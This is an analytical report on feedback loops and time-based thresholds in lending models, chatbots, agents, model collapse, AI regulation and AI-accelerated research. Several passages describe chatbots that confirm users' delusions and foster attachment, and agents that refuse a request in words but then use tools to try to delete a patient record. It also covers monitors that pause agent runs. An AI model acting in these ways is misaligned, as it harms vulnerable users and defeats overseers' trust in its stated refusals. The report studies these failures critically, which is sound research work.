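The operator should agree on its responses before launch, because the gap keeps growing while people discuss what to do. If a gap grows at a rate *g* per quarter and a remedy takes *d* quarters to work, the operator has to start when the gap reaches

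threshold / (1 + *g*)ᵈ

For the lender whose gap starts at 2 points and grows by 15% a quarter, the threshold is 5 points. If a rise can take up to a quarter to appear in a reading and another quarter to confirm, and the remedy then needs two quarters to work, the first alarm should be set four quarters' growth below the threshold, at 5 / 1.15⁴, or about 2.9 points.

| Alarm level | Threshold | Owner | Action | Maximum delay |
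|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | Gap above 2.9 points in one quarter | Monitoring analyst | Check the records, pause automatic retraining and look for the cause | 2 weeks |
| 2. Act early | Gap above 2.9 points for two quarters in a row | Head of lending | Send borderline refusals to reviewers and test new cut-offs in simulation | 1 month |
| 3. Breach | Gap above 5 points in one quarter | Chief risk officer | Switch to the cut-off that did best in simulation, or to the previous model | 1 week |
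| 4. Severe breach | Gap above 8 points, or still above 5 two quarters after the level 3 action | Chief executive | Withdraw the model and use a fallback chosen before launch | 2 working days |

If the readings were exact, this lender's gap would trigger level 1 at the end of the third quarter and level 2 at the end of the fourth. A remedy that works within two quarters would take effect when the gap was about 4.6 points, just before the breach.

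Noise in the readings triggers the lowest levels most often, so those levels should call for the least disruptive actions. With 2,000 applicants per group each quarter, a lender whose true gap stays at 2 points would reach level 1 by chance in more than a quarter of readings, level 2 in about 8% and level 3 in about 3%. It would almost never reach 8 points. An operator with fewer applicants would need longer measurement periods or higher alarm levels.

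The plan also has to fit the available staff. If the lender sends 10% of its 4,000 quarterly applications to review, a reviewer who handles ten a day needs 40 working days. One person could do this in a quarter, but not if the share rose to 20%.

Each level also needs a rule for standing down, such as two quarters in a row below 2.9 points. Without one, the lender might switch back and forth between two models as noisy readings cross the threshold, which would create a new cycle. If an owner misses the deadline, the alarm should pass automatically to the owner of the next level.

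## Chatbots, agents and models trained on model output

Language models can be part of three feedback loops, each with its own time step. In a conversation, a chatbot's reply affects what the user writes next, so the step is a turn (one message and one reply). An agent that uses software tools reads its own earlier actions and notes before it acts again, so the step is an action or a working session. When developers train a new model on text that older models produced, the step is one generation of models.

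Conversations are the easiest of the three to study because a simulated conversation takes minutes and leaves a complete log, while the outcome of a loan takes years to observe.

### Counting failures by turn

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards. A test that sends one message would check only the first reply.

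A longer test can still mislead if the evaluator measures only the share of replies that are harmful. Suppose two chatbots each hold 100 ten-turn conversations, and at every turn 10 of each chatbot's 100 replies are harmful. Chatbot A's harmful replies all fall in the same ten conversations, while chatbot B's are spread across all 100, one in each.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies at every turn | 10% | 10% |
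| Conversations without a failure after turn 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Conversations without a failure after turn 5 | 90% | 50% |
| Conversations without a failure after turn 10 | 90% | 0% |

The last three rows are points on a survival curve, which plots the share of conversations still without a failure at each turn. The failure rate per message is the same for both chatbots at every turn, but A exposes ten people to harm and B exposes all 100. The survival curve counts only the first failure in each conversation and doesn't show that each of A's ten people received ten harmful replies, so an evaluator needs both the curve and the failure rate per message.

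Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, link the curve to the hazard *h*(*t*), the chance that a conversation fails at turn *t* if it has not failed before:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*))

Chatbot B's hazard rises from 10% at the first turn (10 of 100 conversations) to 11% at the second (10 of the remaining 90) and 100% at the tenth.

Real conversations end at different times. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which trains models to stay safe over ten turns, accounts for this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool from medical statistics. The estimator calculates the failure rate at each turn using only the conversations still running. For example, suppose 5 of 100 conversations fail at turn 1, 45 users then leave, and 5 of the remaining 50 conversations fail at turn 2. The raw share without a failure is 90%, but the estimator gives 0.95 × 0.90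 = 85.5%. It assumes that the users who left would have seen failures at the same rate as those who stayed. This assumption is doubtful in a feedback loop, because the replies users get may influence whether they leave.

### Abandoning a correct answer

Li and colleagues applied survival analysis to 36,951 conversation turns from nine models. Each conversation began with a correct answer, and the user then pushed back up to eight times. A conversation counted as failed at the first wrong answer. An abrupt change from one user message to the next sharply raised the hazard of failure.

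The second finding, that gradual change seemed to protect the models, is less secure. One of the two statistical models behind it summarises change over a whole conversation, and longer conversations have more time to accumulate change. Longer survival may therefore explain part of the accumulated change, rather than the reverse. Li and colleagues also report that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change had a median survival of only 4.2 turns, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

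They turned the curve into a monitor that estimates the chance of a failure within the next two turns:

risk = 1 − *S*(*t* + 2) / *S*(*t*)

If 80% of similar conversations survive to turn 3 and 60% survive to turn 5, a conversation that has reached turn 3 has a 25% risk of failing by turn 5. On 140 test conversations, the monitor gave a warning in 76% of those that failed, typically two turns before the failure, and in 19% of those that did not fail.

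Those rates would produce many false alarms in ordinary use. In the test, 88 of the 140 conversations failed, so most warnings were right. If only 1% of conversations fail, 10,000 conversations contain 100 failures. The monitor would catch 76 of them and raise about 1,880 false alarms, so only 4% of its warnings would be right. That could be acceptable if each warning led to a response that takes little effort, such as a second check by another model, but probably not if each went to a human review team.

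Eight turns may also be too few. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tested instruction-following, a different skill from staying safe, in dialogues of up to 50 turns. The best models had failed in half their dialogues by about turn 15, and the others by about turn 10, so an eight-turn test would have ended before either point.

### How a chatbot can strengthen a false belief

Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that strangers are sending them coded messages. They discuss this with a chatbot, which agrees five times. If the user assumes that each agreeing reply is twice as likely if the belief is true than if it is false, their odds go from 4 to 1 against to 8 to 1 in favour, a probability of 89%. Each update is reasonable if the replies are impartial. But a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with its users, would have agreed either way, so its replies are not evidence for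 the belief.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates this loop with users who reason perfectly but do not know that the chatbot is sycophantic. It ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted those in which the user's belief ever crossed a fixed threshold. The share that crossed is one minus the survival probability by the end of the conversation. More sycophancy led to more crossings, beyond the effect of a chatbot making things up.

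Real chat logs contain chatbot behaviour that could feed such a loop. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of the chatbots' messages to participants ascribed grand significance to the user, for example by telling them that an idea could be worth billions. This percentage is calculated over all messages, so it doesn't measure whether the behaviour increased as the conversations went on.

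In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) measured chatbot responses turn by turn. They simulated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns with six models. Each simulated user grew more distressed and, in the last four turns, talked about harming themselves or others. Every conversation had a matched control with the same pattern of distress but no delusion. At each turn, a judge model recorded whether the chatbot directed the user towards help.

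The results depended mainly on the model. Fewer than 5% of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the user's delusion, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53 to 61% for three smaller open models. In the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B, one of the smaller models, offered help in 37.2% of its replies to users without delusions and 8.3% of those to users with them. The share of conversations with at least one such offer fell from 66% to 22%.

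If offers of help were independent from turn to turn, a rate of 37.2% per reply would have produced at least one offer in 84% of conversations within four turns. The measured figure was 66%, which suggests that the offers cluster, with some users getting several and others none, though the two rates may not average over exactly the same conversations.

When Aquilina and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's distress before replying, the models detected it in at least 88% of the late turns, with or without delusions, so their failures were not due to missing it. In conversations with delusions, long runs of replies that accepted the user's premise were associated with fewer offers of help. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged premise makes the next harder to challenge, but their evidence is correlational. How quickly the distress built up made almost no difference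 to the average outcome.

They also tried instructing the model to check for delusions and then write itself guidance on how to reply. This made it confirm delusions less, but instructing it only to check for distress did not. The simulated user reacts to each reply, however, so two versions of a chatbot soon face different conversations, much as two lending policies face different induced populations. Aquilina and colleagues propose replaying the same fixed conversation history to each version, which isolates the effect of the instructions on one reply. Only live conversations show how the feedback between user and chatbot develops, so an evaluator choosing between two versions needs both tests.

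### Growing attachment within twelve turns

A user's attachment to a chatbot can escalate in a similar way. The user says something slightly too affectionate, the chatbot accepts it, and the user starts from there next time. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had one model play four adult users in 800 conversations of up to 12 turns with eight chatbots. In some conversations the user treated the chatbot as a person, became attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three. A control group did none of these. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (maintains a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the behaviour).

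Under combined pressure, the overall score rose significantly above the control for six of the eight chatbots, all except Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the results for accepting that the chatbot is a person, where a score of at least 2 counts as a failure.

| Chatbot | Average change in score per turn | Median turn of first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.00 | None |
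| GPT-5 | 0.00 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +0.29 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.34 | 5 |

GPT-5 looks as bad as Gemini 3 Flash by median turn of failure, although GPT-5's score did not rise at all. This is probably because the medians leave out conversations that never failed. If 2 of 20 conversations fail, at turns 4 and 6, the median is 5 and 90% survive. If all 20 fail around turn 5, the median is also 5 but none survive. A survival curve would distinguish these cases, but it would have to account for conversations that ended early because the simulated user gave up after repeated refusals.

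The choice of judge matters even more for thresholds. Singh and colleagues had a second model score every reply. The first judge gave a 0 to 52.4% of replies, the second to only 8.9%. Ordinary control conversations averaged 0.29 with the first judge and 1.21 with the second, so they would pass a threshold of 1 with the first and fail it with the second. The judges ranked the eight chatbots almost identically but reached different verdicts on 10 of 24 planned comparisons. An evaluator who sets a threshold on such a score therefore has to specify the judge and its version, and has to set a new threshold when changing judges.

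Twelve-turn conversations are also much shorter than the cases that prompted this research, some of which involved months of daily use. Singh and colleagues therefore think their results probably understate the problem.

### Effects over weeks and months

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials that measured AI's effects on 3,534 people in Britain. In the larger trial, 2,028 people talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make its manner warmer or colder, on a scale from −1 to 1.

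| Measure (0 to 100 points) | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| How much more engaging people found warm models than cold ones | 11 points in session 1 | 4 points in session 20 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | | Rose by 1.9 points a week |
| Feeling understood by the model | | Fell by 1.7 points a week |

The last two rows are averages over all versions of the model. Sadness at parting was on average 6 points higher with warm models than with cold ones, and the difference grew. The appeal of the warm models faded while attachment increased, so an evaluator who tracked only satisfaction would have concluded that the loop was weakening. Four weeks of use did not detectably improve people's mental or social health.

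Most of the rise in sadness came in the trial's final week, when people were about to lose daily access. A three-week trial would have missed most of the rise, and because this one ended after four weeks, it is unknown whether the rise would have continued. Kirk and colleagues also found that moderately warm models produced the most attachment. They place the typical model released in 2025 at 0.28 on their scale, already on the warm side.

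*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about a year. It reports that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey. These included 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, and the study kept them in the analysis with a usage of zero, as an evaluator should. The study adjusted statistically for the people who did not return, but no adjustment can confirm how they were doing. It also did not assign people to use the service, so other changes in their lives may explain part of the link.

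### What developers report about long conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that the company's latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations", based on a test using difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The post's text does not define "longer" or "reliability". If 95% is the share of conversations without a failure, the result is a point on a survival curve. If it is the share of acceptable replies, and failures are independent, about 36% of 20-turn conversations would be free of failures (0.95²⁰).

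OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gives no starting rates. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different numbers of people at risk.

The same update extends the safeguards across conversations. A separate model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT uses them when a serious concern arises later. In multi-conversation tests, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time but has not published how long. This retention period limits how long a warning sign can affect later replies.

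Researchers' thresholds for conversations mostly define when a single reply counts as a failure. Singh and colleagues count a score of at least 2 out of 3 as a failure, and *SaFeR-Steer* counts a safety score below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. *SaFeR-Steer* also labels survival rates below 50% as a high-risk zone on a graph, but 50% would be a very lenient requirement for a product. None of these developers or researchers has set a maximum share of conversations that may fail by a given turn. OpenAI's 95% is a test result, and the company has not promised to withdraw a model that falls below it.

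A developer could set a time-indexed threshold such as "at least 99% of high-risk test conversations have no failure by turn 50". Supporting that claim with 95% confidence takes 299 conversations if none of them has a failure. At 50 turns each, that is about 15,000 replies to judge, which is affordable if a model does the judging.

### Agents that act on their own past output

An agent's errors can do more lasting damage than a chatbot's because they can end up in files, saved notes and the results of earlier commands, which the agent then uses as evidence for its next action.

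Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, gave seven models access to files and a programming tool for up to ten turns. In one task, a user asked the models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six of the seven refused in words, but four of those six then used their tools on the task anyway. In one run, the model called the request unethical, read the database several times and then tried to run code to delete the record. Yu and colleagues call this pattern safety drift.

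Each run's score is the safety of the words minus the safety of the actions, where safe is 1 and unsafe is 0. Four models scored 1 and two scored 0. Mistral-7B scored −1 because it never refused in words but took no unsafe action. Four of the seven models (57%) showed the drift, but the average score is 0.43 because the −1 cancels one of the positive scores. An evaluator should count the positive scores separately, as with cumulative excess.

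Yu and colleagues state that the score covers a whole run and serves only to identify runs worth inspecting, so despite its name it does not measure drift over time. An evaluator could get a time-indexed metric from the same logs by recording the number of turns between the refusal and the first unsafe action, then plotting a survival curve. The evidence is also thin, because the study had only four tasks, the results for this one are single runs, and any tool use counted as unsafe, even reading the file. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are well behind those of late 2026.

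The second fault they measured, operational hallucination, occurs when a model acts as though a task were unfinished when nothing has changed. They flag it after three identical tool calls in a row. On a harmless task, Llama-3.1 calculated the correct average profit within a few turns, then recalculated it until the ten turns ran out. None of the other models did this on the harmless task, but three did when the request was unethical.

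Yu and colleagues propose a program that compares each action with the agent's earlier refusals and stops the run if the agent contradicts them or makes no progress. In this report's terms, it is a shield. On the recorded logs, it flagged every case of safety drift before the first change to a file. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program reuses the detection logic from the study's scoring and nobody has yet run it on a live agent.

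Developers have also seen drift in newer agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that works alone for long periods. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept them aligned for longer. It also paused access to the model after failures that its existing tests had missed, then restored limited access with a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no rates, and a replayed run does not always repeat the original behaviour.

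### The case for judging whole trajectories

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that evaluators should judge an agent's full sequence of steps, or trajectory, and not each step alone. A harmful result can come from steps that each look harmless. Risk can also build up through repeated tests of a boundary, gradual changes of goal, and saved memories. The article is a perspective piece with no new data, but OpenAI reached the same view after watching its own model.

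The strength of their case depends on how the hazard changes. If it were constant, short tests would be enough, because an evaluator could extrapolate from them to longer runs. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing at each of its first 40 steps and a 2% chance at each of the next ten. In a ten-step test, 99% of runs would finish without a failure. Extrapolating from that result gives 95% after 50 steps, but the true figure is 79%.

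If a monitor evaluates only complete trajectories, however, the agent may already have deleted the file by the time the run ends. Irreversible actions therefore still need individual checks, and the monitor has to evaluate the trajectory while it is unfinished. A guarantee that holds however often the monitor does this requires one of the always-valid tests described earlier.

An agent's memory extends its trajectory across multiple runs. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that an agent may later treat a saved note as established fact. Suppose an agent saves one note per session and each note independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. After 100 sessions, there is a 63% chance that its memory contains at least one wrong note. If every note expires after ten sessions, the chance stays below 10%.

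Expiry works less well if an agent can read a wrong note and write a new one based on it, with a new expiry date. If each wrong note leads on average to more than one other before it expires, the number of wrong notes grows despite the limit. Kasneci and Kasneci propose a similar measure, the rate at which planted content spreads from one session to another. They also recommend labelling each note with its source and checking old notes before any important action.

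For agents, the published numbers again mostly define what counts as a fault, such as three identical calls. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest reporting the survival rate of safety boundaries over more than 50 turns. They also call for rules that stop a release when failures pass a specified level, but do not propose one. OpenAI has not published the level at which its monitor pauses a run. For memory, neither Kasneci and Kasneci nor OpenAI gives a maximum age for a note or a maximum rate of spread.

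### When a model's output trains the next model

Models also learn from text that earlier models wrote, whether developers generate it on purpose or collect it from the web. Over several generations, this can lead to model collapse, the loss of rare features and eventually of quality.

Rare cases can disappear by chance alone when models are trained on model output. Suppose a data set has 900 routine records and 100 rare ones, each of a different kind. A model learns the data set perfectly and generates 1,000 new records by drawing from it at random with replacement. Each later model trains only on the previous model's output. Each rare kind has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being missing from the first generated set, and once it is missing, later models cannot produce it.

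| Generation | Average number of rare records | Average number of rare kinds left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (real data) | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 63 |
| 2 | 100 | 47 |
| 5 | 100 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 16 |

The share of rare records stays at 10% on average because the surviving kinds become more common as others vanish. An evaluator who tracked only that share would see no trend while 84 of the 100 kinds disappeared. Real models also make learning errors, which this example leaves out.

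Ilia Shumailov and co-authors made the problem widely known in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text the previous one had produced. Later generations overproduced common text, lost the rare kinds and made errors that the first model would not have made. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original data in each generation's training.

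### Keeping the real data

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers don't normally throw away their old data. If developers add each generation's output to a pool that still contains the real records, every rare kind stays in the pool. Random errors also matter less with each generation, because the *n*th batch makes up only 1/*n* of the pool and shifts it less than the one before.

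In the example, a fresh batch of 1,000 records has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points in its share of rare records. If each batch replaces the last, the variances (squared errors) add up in full, and after 100 generations the share has a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the batches accumulate, the total variance can never exceed that of a single batch multiplied by

1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + … = π²/6 − 1 ≈ 0.64

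The standard deviation therefore stays below 0.8 points no matter how many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for a simple statistical model. In experiments with small generative models, they found that accumulating the data prevented collapse.

The two results are consistent because they assume different things about the old data. Accumulation also protects less if developers train on only part of the pool. After ten generations, real records make up one eleventh of the pool, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 91 of them. An archive of old human text also cannot contain rare cases that first arose after its date, such as a new disease, so developers need new real data to cover them.

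By 2026, the dispute had moved from whether collapse can happen to whether developers will have the data to prevent it. Kasneci and Kasneci conclude that its severity and timing depend on access to fresh, curated human data and on how developers manage their training sets. They also describe a related risk, retrieval collapse, in which systems that search the web find more and more machine-written pages. Answers may stay accurate for a while even as their sources become less varied. They say the evidence for this is still emerging.

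### A threshold for each generation

Since rare cases disappear first, a per-generation threshold could require each model to handle a minimum share of the rare kinds of cases in a fixed set of human data. Every model has to be measured against that original set, because if each only had to keep 95% of the kinds its predecessor kept, ten generations could all meet the threshold and leave about 60% of them (0.95¹⁰). Ten generations could take less time if AI speeds up AI research.

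Measuring the loss of rare kinds of output takes many samples. If a kind should appear once in 1,000 outputs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 outputs without it to conclude with 95% confidence that it has become rarer. Asking the model directly about each rare case takes fewer samples, but it tests whether the model can still produce the case, not how often it does so unprompted. That frequency matters more here because the next model trains on this one's unprompted outputs.

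A developer could also limit the share of machine-written text in the training data. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend monitoring that share and keeping access to human text, but they do not name a maximum. The right maximum would depend on whether the machine-written text replaces human text or is added to it, and developers cannot always tell machine-written text from human text in web data. No developer appears to have published a threshold of either kind.

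## Rules that set time limits, rates and review dates

Some laws and company policies require organisations to test automated systems more than once. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring and recruitment software, to keep checking them after launch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to an AI medical device in advance. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools.

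| Rule | What to measure | How often | Threshold | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether the system still meets the Act's requirements | Throughout its lifetime, at intervals the provider chooses | The provider chooses | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system |
| FDA change plans | Whether a modified model meets the plan's criteria | Before each planned change goes live | The manufacturer proposes it and the FDA approves it | The manufacturer does not release the change |
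| New York City | The ratio between groups' selection rates | In the year before use | None | No consequence for a bad ratio, but fines for skipping the audit |

### The European provision on feedback loops

Article 15 of the AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and address any such loops with suitable measures.

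The provision on loops covers a lender that updates its model after every repayment or default, but not one that starts with an identical model and leaves it unchanged for three years. Yet the second lender's refusals also alter the records that it will score next year. A lender that retrains its model quarterly is a harder case, because the article doesn't specify whether periodic retraining counts as continuing to learn.

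Article 15 still requires the second lender's model, like every high-risk system, to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. Article 72 also requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Neither article sets a fairness metric, a measurement interval or a threshold. Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but leaves the provider to define them. A provider could therefore plan a check that cannot detect the harm, such as measuring the equal opportunity gap only among approved applicants, where it is always zero.

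Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, and sooner if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory lending could qualify. But a provider that checks for discrimination once a year could report it more than a year after it began and still meet the deadline.

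None of this applies to lenders yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which became law in July, postponed the requirements for credit scoring, recruitment and other listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 72 monitoring is a check on compliance with these requirements, so there is little to monitor until they apply.

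Most systems already in use on those dates will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. This exemption works poorly for systems with feedback loops, because a lender's population can change a great deal while its model's design stays the same. It also gives providers a reason to keep an old model when drift has made a new one necessary.

### Approving a change before anyone makes it

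In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. A manufacturer that stays within its plan can update the device's model without a new application. The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the protocol for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If a modified model fails the criteria in the protocol, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the model.

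The manufacturer thus commits to a threshold before seeing the results, so it cannot choose a convenient one later. But a harmful update can still meet the plan's threshold if the system has altered the test data. In the earlier hospital example, the model's alerts led to treatment that cut the flagged patients' risk of deterioration from 50% to 25%. Suppose the plan allows retraining and requires the model's predicted risk for these patients to be within 5 points of the observed risk.

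| | Predicted risk | Observed risk in the hospital's records | Meets the criterion? | Deteriorations per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 25% | No | 60 |
| Retrained model | 25% | 25% | Yes | 100 |

The retrained model meets the criterion even though it again stops sending alerts for these patients. The plan would have prevented this if it had required an estimate of each patient's risk without treatment, or a trial that compared patients' outcomes under the two models.

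A change plan also does little about a model that nobody changes. The FDA may require a manufacturer to notify it if a device doesn't work as intended under the plan, but this depends on someone detecting the problem. In draft guidance of January 2025, the agency recommended that manufacturers describe how they will monitor performance in use. That September, it asked the public how to measure such performance and what should trigger a response, which suggests it had no general threshold of its own.

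### A yearly audit with no minimum score

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects or rejects candidates, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 160 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 16% ÷ 20%, or 0.8.

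American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others. The law relies on publicity to discourage unfair tools.

The published figures can also be badly out of date. Suppose an auditor finds an average gap of 3 points in twelve months of records, and the gap is growing by 15% a quarter. The average approximates the gap in the middle of that year. By the end of the year, the gap is about 4 points, and it reaches 6.9 a year later, when the employer needs a new audit.

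An impact ratio can also improve because rejected candidates have stopped applying, as in the earlier lending simulation. An auditor could detect this by reporting the number of applicants from each group over time.

Evidence on compliance is discouraging. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool. The researchers could not determine how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

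The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Fines start at up to $500 and rise to up to $1,500, and each day of use counts separately. A year of unaudited use could therefore cost an employer about $550,000, but that penalty is serious only if the city is likely to impose it.

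### A checklist that asks about change

Audit checklists can cover feedback loops directly. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is an assessment catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems. It treats "control of dynamics" as a separate risk area under several headings, including fairness and transparency. In each risk area, the developer analyses the risk, sets criteria and documents measures, and the assessor then judges them as a whole.

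The catalogue leaves room for different numbers because, as Poretschkin and colleagues note, suitable criteria depend heavily on the application. The lender from the earlier response plan might complete the fairness entry like this:

| Part of the entry | What the lender could write |
|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Refusals change credit records, and only approved applicants supply repayment data |
| Criteria | A demographic parity gap of at most 5 points each quarter, with early action above 2.9 |
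| Measures: data | Approve a few random applicants near the cut-off |
| Measures: AI component | Pause automatic retraining when the gap exceeds 2.9 |
| Measures: embedding in other software | Log the model's original decisions alongside any overrides |
| Measures: operation | Measure the gap quarterly and name the person who responds |

This format combines the metric, threshold and response, which none of the three public rules does for a feedback loop in lending. But its criteria depend on the risk analysis. A developer who doesn't realise that refusals change credit records will write criteria for some other risk, and an assessor who checks only those criteria will pass the system. The catalogue is also voluntary, so a developer who expects to fail can decline the assessment.

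### Thresholds on the speed of AI research

AI companies use their models to help build better models, which creates a feedback loop between generations. Three companies' safety frameworks set a threshold for how fast this loop can run before the company must respond.

| Framework | Threshold | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline rate | Record critical development work, and strengthen security and alignment tests |
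| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A new generation of model in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", for several months | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI | Tighten security and review the case that the model is safe |

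Each threshold limits a rate of change, so a company needs a baseline rate and enough time to measure the new rate. Google DeepMind's wording specifies neither a number nor a time period, so two evaluators with the same data could disagree about whether the company had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities improve. The company clarified this after readers of an earlier version could not tell whether the doubling applied to the pace of AI progress or to researchers' productivity (Anthropic, 2026).

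By the estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a company would cross a threshold of doubled researcher productivity long before one of doubled overall progress. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires better algorithms to arrive 2 to 3 times as fast, since growth in computing power supplies the rest. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, and researchers would have to become 4 to 9 times as productive to double overall progress.

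### How late a measured doubling arrives

Suppose progress has been running at the baseline rate and suddenly speeds up to *v* times that rate. If a company measures progress over the past twelve months, then *m* months after the change (for *m* up to 12) the measured rate is

1 + (*v* − 1) × *m* / 12

If the rate has doubled, the measurement reaches 1.25 after three months, 1.5 after six and 2 after a full year. If it has tripled, the measurement reaches 2 after six months. Measuring over three months would be quicker, but only a few new models might appear in that time, so the result would be noisier.

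Anthropic's policy avoids some of this delay because it applies when the company either observes or expects a doubling. The company has used the second condition. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a financial filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, the company had said that its newest released model did not seem to meet the threshold by itself.

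METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just tried to measure the speed-up from inside the company by comparing how fast a combined benchmark score grew before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

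The first two rows appear in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and the third in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding more unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

These measurements don't show whether Anthropic crossed a threshold of 2, because the data fit values both above and below it. The baseline is also uncertain. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look larger. METR also had to judge how much of the speed-up was due to AI, as the policy requires, and guessed about 80%, with substantial uncertainty.

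Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the report's private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. If the models had crossed it, the public learned of this nearly four months later.

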